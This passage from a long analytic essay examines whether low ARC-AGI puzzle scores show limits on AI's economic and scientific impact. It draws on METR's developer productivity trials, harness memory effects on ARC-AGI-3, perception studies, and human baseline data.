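Sales reflect what customers expect to gain, and customers can be wrong. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found an example of this among programmers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, that took about two hours each. The researchers randomly chose whether developers could use AI on each task. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading coding models when the trial began in February 2025.

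The developers predicted that AI would shorten their work by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened it by 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI. Because there were so few developers, the true slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from about 2% to 40%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted time savings of nearly 40%, so the error was not limited to people who enjoyed using the tools.

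This is strong evidence that people can overestimate how useful AI is, so we should have less confidence in customer testimonials like Rakuten's. It also shows how much a coding benchmark can leave out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could fix well over half of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, but large, mature projects have standards of style, testing and documentation that no automatic test fully covers.

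But the trial doesn't show that weak fluid reasoning caused the slowdown. Becker and colleagues thought the likely reasons included the projects' size, the AI's unreliable code, and the models' lack of the developers' unwritten knowledge. The last reason is closer to Patel's complaint that models can't build up experience than to a failure at grid puzzles. The developers were also unusually hard to help because they knew their code so well. A newcomer to the same project might have gained a good deal.

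METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. METR concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that the data were too unreliable to measure AI's current effect. A growing number of developers declined to take part or withheld certain tasks because they did not want to work without AI. If AI helped most on the withheld tasks, leaving them out would make it look less useful than it was. Time had also become harder to measure, because developers can now work on one task while an AI agent works on another.

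Some people reported the second experiment as an 18% gain in speed. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) warns against that reading because the 18% comes from the same compromised data, though METR thought AI was probably helping developers more in early 2026 than a year before. The developers' reluctance to give up AI is some evidence of that too, but participants in the first trial had also believed AI was saving them time.

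### What the cases prove against each claim

The 2025 models don't refute the score claim, because none of them was transformative in Karnofsky's sense. In the third quarter of 2025, Anthropic's sales were running at about $5.6 billion a year, in a world economy of well over $100 trillion. A year later the rate was $68 billion, still less than 0.1% of the world economy. Customers may gain more than they pay, but not by enough to make the models transformative. The cases do refute the stronger claim that a model with a low score can't earn billions of dollars or contribute to new mathematics.

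AlphaEvolve challenges the ability claim most strongly, because scientific discovery is where that claim looked most plausible. Language models that almost certainly failed the puzzles helped to find new results on problems where a computer could score the candidates. Anyone who still thinks that transformative science requires fluid reasoning has to argue either that the loop as a whole must have it, or that it is needed for research that no evaluator covers. The second argument has some support from Novikov and colleagues, who say that AlphaEvolve cannot handle tasks that need hands-on experiments. Such tasks make up a large part of biology, chemistry and medicine.

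These cases are not evidence against the whole-system claim, because people with fluid reasoning took part in every one. They chose the mathematical problems, wrote the evaluators, built the checking loop for the Olympiad and decided which of o3's reports described a real flaw. But the cases show that this human contribution can be small compared with the work it makes possible. Google's engineers had to define what counted as a faster calculation, and the search then did in days what used to take specialists months.

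The evidence gives more support to the package claim, because AI had valuable abilities without good puzzle scores for only about a year. OpenAI's main model scored 9.9% on ARC-AGI-2 in August 2025 and 92.5% in July 2026, when ARC Prize tested GPT-5.6. If training on similar puzzles produced much of that rise, the underlying ability may have lagged further behind. GPT-5.6's low score on ARC-AGI-3 is consistent with this.

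## What a failing score shows about a model

By July 2026, leading models could solve most of the grid puzzles but still did badly at the games of ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the same month that it proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for about 50 years. The conjecture is about graphs, which are sets of points connected by lines. It says that every graph has a collection of loops, called cycles, that together run along each line exactly twice, unless the graph has a line whose removal would disconnect part of it.

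Alberto Romero, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, an essay for his newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, took the score as a sign of a deep gap. He asked how a model that could make progress on Erdős problems, a collection of open questions in mathematics, could do so badly at games that people learn in a few minutes. Following Chollet's distinction, he answered that models are very good at problems that resemble their training data but struggle with those that don't, and that we are "still quite far from AGI".

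But Romero called the score scandalously good as well as scandalously bad. It was about 18 times GPT-5.5's score from three months earlier. He quoted ARC Prize's analysis, which found that GPT-5.6 Sol almost always figured out how a game worked and lost later, when it had to combine what it had learned into a long plan. Romero suspected that the model was intelligent enough to do much better and mainly needed a better way to remember its plans. He thought models might master the benchmark by the end of the year, which turned out to be right.

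The proof and the game score are also hard to compare directly. OpenAI's *A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* is only three pages long and relies on an earlier result that mathematicians need to consider only graphs in which three lines meet at every point. The proof shows how to give each line two of eight labels so that, at every point, each label appears on exactly two lines or on none. The lines that share a label form cycles, and because each line has two labels, the cycles cover it twice. According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, the proof needed few new ideas and mostly combined methods that people had already tried. Someone who accepts the necessity claim could therefore attribute the proof largely to the model's knowledge of mathematics.

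The model also had much more help with the proof than with ARC-AGI-3, where a single agent played each game through a bare interface. For the proof, OpenAI prompted it to divide the work among up to 64 agents and to spend at least eight hours before giving up, although it finished in just under an hour, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*.

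### How the harness made the model forget

OpenAI's researchers found the low score puzzling because GPT-5.6 Sol could play other games well. It had finished Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen, and it had beaten a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026) traces much of the problem to the official harness.

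The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to interpret the game from the beginning each time. It could still see what it had done and any brief notes it had written.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model received each 64-by-64 frame as text, which took at least 4,096 characters, so the conversation could hold at most 42 frames. By the 50th move, a model could no longer see what happened when it first tried the controls.

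OpenAI then ran the games through its own developer interface with two settings also used in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. One kept the model's private reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, summarised a conversation that had grown too long instead of cutting off its beginning. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model also produced a sixth as much output, measured in tokens, because it no longer had to work out the game again on every move. It completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official harness.

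These scores are not directly comparable with the official 7.8%, which comes from the 55 semi-private games. OpenAI reported no semi-private score with the new settings, so the experiment doesn't show how much those settings would have raised the 7.8%. The claim in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* has the same problem, because it compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Claude Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private ones. ARC Prize has also been inconsistent about which set is harder, describing the public games as easier at launch but as harder in its current testing policy.

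OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model was better than its official score, but other researchers raised the score much further. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes a harness in which the model stores what it learns in long-term memory and writes a program that imitates the game. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% on the public games with this harness.

| Conditions for GPT-5.6 Sol | Games | Score |
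|---|---|---|
| Official harness | 55 semi-private | 7.8% |
| Official harness | 25 public | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's two settings | 25 public | 38.3% |
| NVIDIA's harness | 25 public | 85.1% |

*Schema* (2026) reports an even larger effect. In four tests with leading models, its harness raised scores on the public games from 1.2–20.2% to 86.1–99.2%. The paper concludes that leading models can understand unfamiliar environments but need the right harness to apply their broad knowledge.

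The NVIDIA and Schema results are weaker evidence about the models themselves than OpenAI's experiment is. Both used harnesses designed to help a model investigate unknown environments, and the designers could study the public games beforehand, so some of the ability came from the designers. OpenAI's settings contain no advice about games and already existed for other purposes.

The Decoder reported that Chollet made a similar distinction in his response to OpenAI. He ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged that comparisons become less equal when each company's model uses different settings, but thought this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize had at first defended its standard approach as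 the fairest way to compare models. The Decoder took Chollet's response as an admission that the official test had put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

### GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7

Two months earlier, ARC Prize had published *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, a detailed study of two models that did even worse. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, although GPT-5.5 had reached 85% on ARC-AGI-2. The foundation examined 160 recorded games together with the models' reasoning. It wrote down a correct strategy for each game, used AI coding agents to look for points where a model departed from it, and checked the findings by hand.

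In the most common failure, a model identified what a control did but not how to use it to reach the game's goal. In one game, the player copies a target picture by turning a bucket and dipping it in paint. Claude Opus 4.7, which scored zero on this game, had identified by its sixth move that one key turned the bucket and another dipped it, but it never combined the two actions into a plan.

The models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as if it were Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Across the recorded games, the two models named Tetris, Frogger, Pong and many others, and wasted moves on controls and goals from those games.

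A model could win a level with a wrong theory of how the game worked. Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 moves using the incorrect theory that a click teleported its character. The first level could be won despite this error, but the second required matching shapes and pushing them, and the model kept clicking on targets until it ran out of moves.

ARC Prize thought that the two models failed in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 settled on a theory quickly and kept it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 produced more theories, often including the right one, but did not commit to any of them. In a game based on mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 correctly described the mirror effect, then returned to guessing that the game was Tetris, Frogger or the Tower of Hanoi.

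OpenAI's later experiment suggests another possible reason that GPT-5.5 kept trying to work out what kind of game it was playing. It may have lost all of its reasoning after every move. Memory loss is a less convincing explanation for Claude Opus 4.7's mistake about teleporting, since the model carried that theory from one level to the next. The study therefore probably recorded a mixture of poor reasoning and poor memory. Its evidence on GPT-5.5 is also indirect, because the model did not reveal its reasoning during the official test. ARC Prize ran it again in a special mode that asked for fuller descriptions of what it was doing.

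The difference between GPT-5.5's scores on the two benchmarks fits this mixed explanation. In ARC-AGI-2, the model sees all the examples at once and answers in a single reply, so it has nothing to remember between requests. ARC-AGI-3 adds exploration and unstated goals, which the designers wanted to test, but its harness also took away most of the model's memory. With NVIDIA's harness, GPT-5.5 scored 50.2% on the public games, and 38.4% when the researchers replaced that harness's memory system with plain text files.

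### Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and the two test conditions

Claude Opus 5 came out between GPT-5.6 Sol's official test and OpenAI's experiment. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that it scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, and that it finished five public games that no model had beaten before. It might have done better on ARC-AGI-3 with more reasoning, because the testers only had time to run the games at its "high" reasoning setting, while the 90.4% came from the "max" setting. Its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol may also be partly due to the interface. According to The Decoder, the two sides disputed whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already offered.

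In September, ARC Prize measured how the interface affected GPT-6 Astra's performance on the semi-private games themselves. It tested the model with and without the provider adapter, which uses the same kind of settings as OpenAI's July experiment. It ran both setups at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
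|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Reasoning effort made almost no difference with the adapter but a very large difference with the standard harness, where the model did worse at low effort than with no reasoning at all. ARC Prize does not explain why. Perhaps a model with its private reasoning switched off does more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the standard harness preserves, while a model on low effort thinks in private and then loses the result.

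ARC Prize kept both conditions because it thinks one shows how models from different companies compare on equal terms and the other shows how well each model performs with the memory features its developer designed for it. GPT-6 Astra took good notes even without those features, inventing a compact shorthand for the positions of objects, the rules of the game and the steps it still had to take.

Neither condition exactly matches the one in which people took the test. ARC Prize's policy is to give humans and AI models the same procedure, but people do not forget their thoughts after each move, so the adapter is the fairer comparison in that respect. But the human testers had no notepad and had to keep everything in their heads, while a model under the standard harness can reread its notes.

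The adapter score is the better guide to AI's economic effects, because companies use models with their memory features switched on. GPT-6 Astra's best run also cost less with the adapter (about $19,000, compared with $26,000 with the standard harness), and the adapter runs used about half as many tokens on the games it solved under both conditions. The standard score matters more for ARC Prize's question of whether a model is an AGI, because the foundation expects an AGI to manage without memory features.

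Some models still do well on the grids of ARC-AGI-2 and badly at the games of ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's results list Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small at 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 has nearly the same score on ARC-AGI-2, 83.9%, but scored 72.4% on ARC-AGI-3. The results page doesn't list the harness used for either game score, so the difference could come from the models' reasoning, their memory features or both.

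### Seeing the grid and inferring the rule

A model can also fail because it misreads the grid. Someone who mistakes two touching blocks for one will probably infer the wrong rule, however well they reason. At the launch of ARC-AGI-3, the foundation argued that perception was not what held models back, because Claude Opus 4.6 could play one game almost perfectly with the harness from Duke University. This showed that the model could read that game's frames well enough to play it with the harness, but not how often misreading caused failures in other games or without the harness.

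Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, tried to separate seeing from reasoning. In the usual test, a model receives all the pictures in a puzzle and has to give the answer. They added an earlier stage in which a model described each picture in words. It saw only one picture at a time, so its descriptions could not hint at the rule connecting them. A model then received the descriptions along with the pictures and had to solve the puzzle.

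On Mini-ARC, a simplified version of the grid puzzles, the descriptions raised GPT-4o's success rate from 8% to 20%. The researchers also used ACRE, a test in which the solver works out which objects make a board light up. LLaVA-1.5, a weaker model, solved 22% of these problems from the pictures alone and 34.5% with its own descriptions. With GPT-4o's descriptions, it solved 82.5%, compared with 93% for GPT-4o by itself. Most of the difference between the two models on this test therefore came from how accurately they perceived the pictures.

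Wang and colleagues also read the models' reasoning and attributed about 80% of failures to perception. That figure probably overstates the role of perception, because they counted only the earliest mistake in each failure, and a model reads the solved examples before it reasons about them. If a model misreads a grid, nobody can tell whether it would have found the rule after reading the grid correctly.

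Their results for 50 Mini-ARC puzzles show how much difference this makes:

| GPT-4o on 50 puzzles | Pictures only | With descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Perception errors | 39 | 24 |
| Reasoning errors | 5 | 13 |
| Correct answers | 6 | 13 |

With the descriptions, GPT-4o made 15 fewer perception errors but eight more reasoning errors, so it gave only seven more correct answers. In roughly half of the cases where better perception helped, the model then failed at the reasoning. Its perception errors had hidden much of its problem with reasoning.

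Both models are old, and the experiment used pictures, while ARC Prize sends models the grids and games as text. Text avoids some perception errors. According to *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025), models did worse when they received ARC-AGI grids as images, because they often confused neighbouring cells in a 20-by-20 grid. But patterns are harder to see in rows of numbers, a problem Patel raised with Chollet, so a model that reads every cell correctly may still miss the shapes the cells form.

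*DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt five public ARC-AGI-3 games so that each situation was a short string of text rather than a large grid, keeping the logic of each game as similar as possible. The results were consistent with the original games being hard partly because of factors such as visual perception. The comparison is only rough, because some of the games depend on space in ways that a short string can't reproduce. A rebuilt game may be easier to reason about as well as easier to read.

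Researchers still disagree about how important perception is in ARC-AGI-3. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines how well models do. But ARC Prize, in an analysis quoted by Romero, concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol lost at planning and never at perception. Both could be right about different models. GPT-5.6 Sol was unusually good at understanding what was on the screen, and ARC Prize considered this its main advantage over earlier models.

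A harness can also hide poor perception. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) notes that the software through which Gemini played Pokémon read the game's memory directly and gave the model a list of the squares it could walk on. The paper found that even leading models could not play through such games without this kind of help. However, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed from images alone, which suggests that at least one model can.

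Tests with ordinary pictures show that perception remains a weakness. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failures by 24 models on visual tasks. It attributed 53% to perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning. Most of the remaining failures involved things that a picture implied but did not show.

*Humanity's First Exam*, by Google researchers (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), reports a similar pattern on 544 questions that people find simple, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question, their average fell to about 86%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with visual questions than with text questions.

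Memory settings cannot explain these mistakes, because each question needed only one reply. But the 73% depends partly on how Kelly and colleagues chose the questions. They built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so it is better at showing where models fail than how often they fail in ordinary use. The weakness also matters in itself, because an AI that miscounts mugs might be unreliable at checking shelves or reading X-rays, and better abstract reasoning would not necessarily help.

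### Weaker evidence for both sides

Low scores are less useful to everyone in the debate about necessity because memory settings and perception problems can also cause them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a 50% chance of having fluid reasoning, and that 95% of models without it would score below 10% on some test. If only 5% of models with fluid reasoning would score that low, then a model that scores below 10% is 95% likely to lack it. But if forgotten moves or misread grids would keep half of the models with fluid reasoning below 10%, then a model with the same score is only about 66% likely to lack it.

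Critics of the claim that transformative AI needs fluid reasoning lose some of their best examples. GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to show that an AI could do important mathematics without this ability, which abstract puzzles test, but it now looks doubtful that the model lacks it. Even under the official harness, it usually worked out the rules of unfamiliar games. Ordinary memory settings nearly tripled its score on the public games, to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

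The models that scored below 10% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, are better examples for the critics. Each prompt contained a complete puzzle, so the harness could not have made the models forget anything. They may have had trouble seeing shapes in rows of numbers, but nobody has shown that this caused most of their failures, and the Mini-ARC results suggest that they would have made many reasoning errors anyway.

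Even if transformative AI requires abstract puzzle-solving, failures caused by test settings that any customer can change don't justify forecasting a limit on AI's economic effects. In the spring of 2026, scores below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 seemed to show that models could hardly adapt to anything new. Some of those failures happened because the test erased the models' reasoning after each move, which a company using the same models would have no reason to do.

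GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8% was still a sign of a real weakness, though a smaller one than the score suggested. With similar memory settings, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 38.3% and GPT-6 Astra nearly 100%. The two figures come from different sets of games, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. GPT-6 Astra was probably much better at working out what to do.

High scores can also mislead, because training on similar puzzles can raise a model's score without making it equally good at other unfamiliar problems. Chollet and colleagues describe such training as a new form of contamination.

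When the first ARC-AGI-4 scores appear, researchers can check for these problems before drawing conclusions. They can run each model with and without its developer's memory features, as ARC Prize now does for ARC-AGI-3, and present the same tasks in several formats, as *DiG-bench* did. They can also read the model's recorded reasoning to see whether it misread the task, forgot something or inferred the wrong rule. If a model kept inferring wrong rules even when it could remember its work and read the task correctly, that would be much better evidence of a limit than GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8%.

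## How ordinary people do on the puzzles

In the ARC Prize Foundation's own tests, people failed about a third of their attempts at the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and more than half of their attempts to finish the public ARC-AGI-3 games. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of both benchmarks therefore doesn't mean that a typical person gets nearly everything right.

### What "humans score 100%" means

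The 100% is the share of puzzles that a group of people solved between them. If ten people each try the same ten puzzles, and two of them solve each puzzle, the group has solved 100% but its average member has solved 20%.

For ARC-AGI-2, the figure means at least two people solved each task, usually out of nine or ten who tried it. For ARC-AGI-3, it means at least two people, out of about ten, finished every level of each game. The foundation calls this its "easy for humans" threshold, although a game can meet it even if eight in ten players fail.

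The foundation's leaderboard lists the human score on ARC-AGI-1 as 98%, which is one real person's score. Two people tried the 100 private tasks, scored 97% and 98%, and together solved all of them. *ARC AGI 2 human baseline surpassed updated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a reader who compares this 98% with the 100% for ARC-AGI-2 will think the newer version is slightly easier for people. ARC Prize (2025) did little to prevent this when it said at launch that the new version kept "the same relative ease for humans", although the technical paper describes the new puzzles as harder for people.

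### Five puzzles each on ARC-AGI-1

*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) measured how typical people do on ARC-AGI-1, using 1,729 participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Most of them received five random puzzles from either the 400 public training tasks or the 400 harder public evaluation tasks. They had three attempts at each puzzle and learned only whether each attempt was right. They earned $10, plus $1 if they had solved one randomly chosen puzzle and described their solution adequately.

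| Result | Training tasks | Evaluation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average success on the first attempt | 59.9% | 47.8% |
| Within two attempts | 72.6% | 60.2% |
| Within three attempts | 76.2% | 64.2% |
| Tasks that at least one person solved | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| People who solved every task they tried | 40.1% | 33.8% |
| People who solved none | 8.6% | 16.7% |

The human average for two attempts on the evaluation tasks, 60.2%, is the fairest figure to compare with an AI model's score because models also get two attempts. It is somewhat uncertain because about a quarter of the people who received those tasks left early. LeGris and colleagues estimate that the average is between 52.4% and 65.4%, depending on how the people who left would have done.

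One person in six solved no evaluation tasks. Five puzzles are a small sample, so someone who could solve 30% of such puzzles would still fail five in a row about 17% of the time. But if everyone had the same 64% chance on every puzzle, fewer than 1% of people would fail all five. Some of those who solved nothing left after a puzzle or two, but some people are probably also much better at the puzzles than others.

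The puzzles also took longer than the 30 seconds that the foundation gives for an average ARC-AGI-1 task. People spent an average of 6 minutes 39 seconds per attempt on the evaluation tasks. They spent much of that time drawing the answer, and LeGris and colleagues estimate that a successful solver spent about a minute and a half per attempt thinking.

### Four averages for ARC-AGI-2

The foundation ran its own tests for the second version. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report in *ARC-AGI-2* that 407 people worked alone at computers in a conference room, in 90-minute sessions. Each received $115 to $150 for attending and $5 for every task solved. The median time on a test grid was 2.3 minutes. Completed tasks took 2.7 minutes on average, about half of the five minutes that the foundation later quoted.

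A candidate task stayed in the benchmark only if at least two people solved it within two attempts. About a third of the candidates had more than one test grid, and those passed this stage if two people solved one of the grids.

Several figures for the average person are in circulation, because they count different things:

| Average success | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 62% | All 13,405 attempts at test grids, including grids from candidates that the foundation dropped |
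| 66% | Attempts at test grids, reported after selection |
| 75% | Attempts averaged by task, reported after selection |
| 53% or lower | An outside estimate for the 120 semi-private tasks used to score commercial models |

Epoch AI's *ARC-AGI-2* gives an average human score of 60%. The paper doesn't report that figure, though its 62% is close. The foundation's website also lists 60%, but doesn't make clear which tasks the figure covers.

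The last row of the table matters most for comparisons with AI. It comes from the LessWrong post, which gives an average of about 4.8 people solving each semi-private task, based on the paper's chart. If nine or ten people tried each task, the average person solved about half. The 75% figure is higher, probably because it includes the large public training set, which is easier.

The selection rule also lets in some tasks that very few people can solve. If only one person in nine can solve a certain kind of puzzle and nine people try it, there is about a 26% chance that at least two succeed and the puzzle passes. Some tasks might also have more than one reasonable answer, as the post suggests, so a careful solver could still be marked wrong. Such tasks can't be common, since GPT-6.2 now scores 95.8%.

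### Programmers did no better

Scores varied considerably among Chollet and colleagues' participants. Faster people tended to be more accurate, so the differences were not just between careful and hasty workers. The researchers also asked participants about their backgrounds, but found no clear, statistically significant relationship between scores and occupation, industry, technical experience, programming skill, mathematical background or experience with puzzles. They concluded that the tasks test general problem-solving rather than knowledge from a particular job or education.

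That conclusion supports the argument for necessity, which requires puzzles that don't reward training. But the same finding raises doubts about the view that demanding work depends on whatever the puzzles measure. One might expect programmers and people with a strong mathematical background to do better, since they presumably meet unfamiliar abstract problems more often than most. Scores on intelligence tests, by contrast, tend to differ between occupations.

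With 407 people, a correlation of about 0.1 would normally be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a weak relationship but probably not a strong one. However, people rated their own skills, and each tried only about 33 test grids, not all the same ones, which makes any real relationship look weaker. The finding is a reason to doubt that technical work requires a high puzzle score, but the study did not measure how well people do their jobs.

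### Who finished the games

For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation invited members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants, while *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. The organisers did not select people for skill at puzzles and never mentioned AI or ARC Prize. Participants received roughly $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished, and tried about nine games on average. They had one attempt at each game, with a soft limit of 20 minutes and a hard limit of 30, but could restart the level they were on.

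The foundation has published results for the 25 public games. People played them 342 times and finished 145 times, or 42%. In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half of the players finished.

| Game | Players | Finished | How far the others got |
|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 | Everyone finished |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 | At least three completed five of the six levels |
| ka59 | 10 | 3 | Three did not complete the first level |
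| sp80 | 12 | 2 | Seven completed two levels or fewer out of six |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 | At least seven completed seven or eight of the nine levels |

A low completion rate can therefore have different causes. Most players of bp35 evidently understood much of the game before they got stuck near the end, while most players of sp80 never got far past the introduction.

### Why the average tester scores 48%

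When OpenAI reported GPT-5.6 Sol's results in July 2026, it estimated from the foundation's gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%. The human reference is still 100%, because the baseline for each level comes only from people who completed that level. Under the same formula, people who got stuck would score zero for that level and every level after it.

In an invented example, ten people play a game with a single level. Six give up, and the other four finish in 10, 15, 20 and 30 moves. The baseline is the third-best result, 20 moves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* caps the score for a whole game at 100%, so the players who took 10, 15 and 20 moves each score 100%. The player who took 30 moves scores (20 ÷ 30)², or 44%, and the six who gave up score zero. The ten players average 34%, although a machine that matched the baseline would score 100%.

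Based on the published results for the public games, unfinished levels alone would have lowered the average score to roughly 59–64%, even if every tester had matched the baseline on each level they completed. The rest of the drop to 48% comes from testers who needed more moves than the baseline to complete a level.

Judging from the calculation, OpenAI's estimate seems about right, although the company had an interest in a low human figure because its own model had just scored 38.3% on the same games. The forum user momom2, working roughly from the foundation's charts, put the human average between 40% and 80%. momom2 also called the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation had chosen its measure to get a striking result. The contrast is misleading, because it compares what some people can do with what a model does on average,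 but the charge is too harsh, since the foundation publishes its rules and has a sound reason to compare machines with people who understood a game. With the average tester at 48%, the gap in March 2026 was smaller than advertised but still very large.

ARC Prize scores commercial models on 55 semi-private games, for which there is no comparable human average. If those games are harder, as the foundation said at launch, the average person would probably score below 48% on them. GPT-6 Astra got a near-perfect score and used fewer moves than the baseline on most levels, so it did much better than an ordinary person would.

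### An argument from ordinary people

Critics of the necessity claim can make a simple argument from these results. The average person fails about half of the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks and more than half of the public games. The participants came from many occupations, and there is no reason to think that those who did badly were unable to hold a job or run a household, so ordinary competence does not require a high score. An AI that could do every job as well as these people do would meet Karnofsky's criterion for jobs. If it also matched them at puzzles, it would score far below the 85% that ARC Prize set as the main goal of its competition.

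The argument is weaker for AI that would transform the world through science. Average people live in an economy that also contains unusually good problem-solvers, and its progress may depend on them. The argument also applies only partly to machines, because a person who is bad at grid puzzles may have other strengths, such as learning steadily over months, that a machine with the same score lacks.

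Defenders of the necessity claim can also lower the threshold. Average people still did far better than the models of their day:

| Test | Average person | Model at the time | Leading model, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 60%, within two attempts | 42% (a system built around GPT-4o, 2024) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | About 50% | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 48% | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 100% |

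Human and model scores often come from different sets of tasks, but the gaps between them on the two newer tests are too large for that to matter. Chollet and colleagues treat any ARC-AGI-2 score below 5% as little more than noise, so o3 had shown almost none of the ability that the average tester clearly had. The averages for people are all consistent with a claim that transformative AI must score at least, say, 20%.

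The argument from ordinary people doesn't refute this version of the claim, but the leading models now meet its requirement. GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2 around the end of 2025, about the same as the average person. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had passed the average person's level on ARC-AGI-3, even under the standard harness. Anyone who treated 100% as the human level would have dated these events too late.

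Another reply is that the tests understate what people can do because participants had little time and little to gain. LeGris and colleagues say that different pay or time pressure might have changed the average in their own study. In the foundation's sessions, a person who gave up on a hard puzzle lost at most $5 and gained time for easier ones. Moving on quickly was the best way to earn money, according to the LessWrong post. The ARC-AGI-2 figures also count viewing a task for more than five seconds as an attempt.

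Persistence seems to have mattered more than the time limit in ARC-AGI-3 games. Half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than 5.9 minutes, although players had at least 20. The foundation had excluded sessions in which people rushed through the games with little effort, so many of the remaining players apparently stopped when they got stuck.

People given more time have finished every public game. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, paid online participants to think aloud as they played, with up to an hour per game and extra pay for extra time. They collected 144 completed runs by 64 people, covering all 25 public games, including bp35 and sp80. They kept only completed runs, and participants first had to beat a practice game within ten minutes, so the study can't show what share of ordinary people would succeed. But the results make it less likely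 that only a few exceptional people can finish the hardest games.

People can also fail a hard item despite having the ability it tests. Liu and colleagues recorded 1,002 times when a player's plan failed, and the player recovered from 916 of these failures. Another 136 times, a player did something unintended, such as clicking just outside a button. All of these players eventually finished the game, but some would have been scored as failures if the session had ended earlier.

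The closeness of a wrong answer to the solution is a poor measure of how well someone understood a grid puzzle. In the study by LeGris and colleagues, almost three-quarters of the wrong answers to evaluation tasks had the correct height and width, and wrong answers of the right size differed from the solution in only about 19% of cells on average. This may reflect partial understanding, but the wrong answers from two systems built on language models were just as close. A nearly correct rule can also produce a grid with many wrong cells.

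LeGris and colleagues argue instead that because somebody solved almost every task, human intelligence is in principle capable of solving any of them. This is a good argument about people in general, but other people's success doesn't show that the one person in six who solved nothing could have done better. Critics need to show only that some competent people really are bad at the puzzles.

The same caution applies to models. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) compares people with three reasoning models on similar puzzles and criticises the usual practice of reporting only accuracy. Still, someone who solves half of a varied set of unfamiliar puzzles has shown that they can often infer a new rule, and their failures show the limits of that ability. The models that solved 3% had not shown this ability, so their scores were a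 better reason to doubt it than an average person's 50%.

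## Abstract reasoning and competence in human life

ARC Prize measured how well people solve its puzzles, but not how well they do their jobs. Psychologists have spent about a century comparing people's scores on similar puzzles with their performance at school and at work. Their results show how much people can achieve despite low scores and what can happen to people who lose the ability to reason about new problems.

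### Raven's matrices

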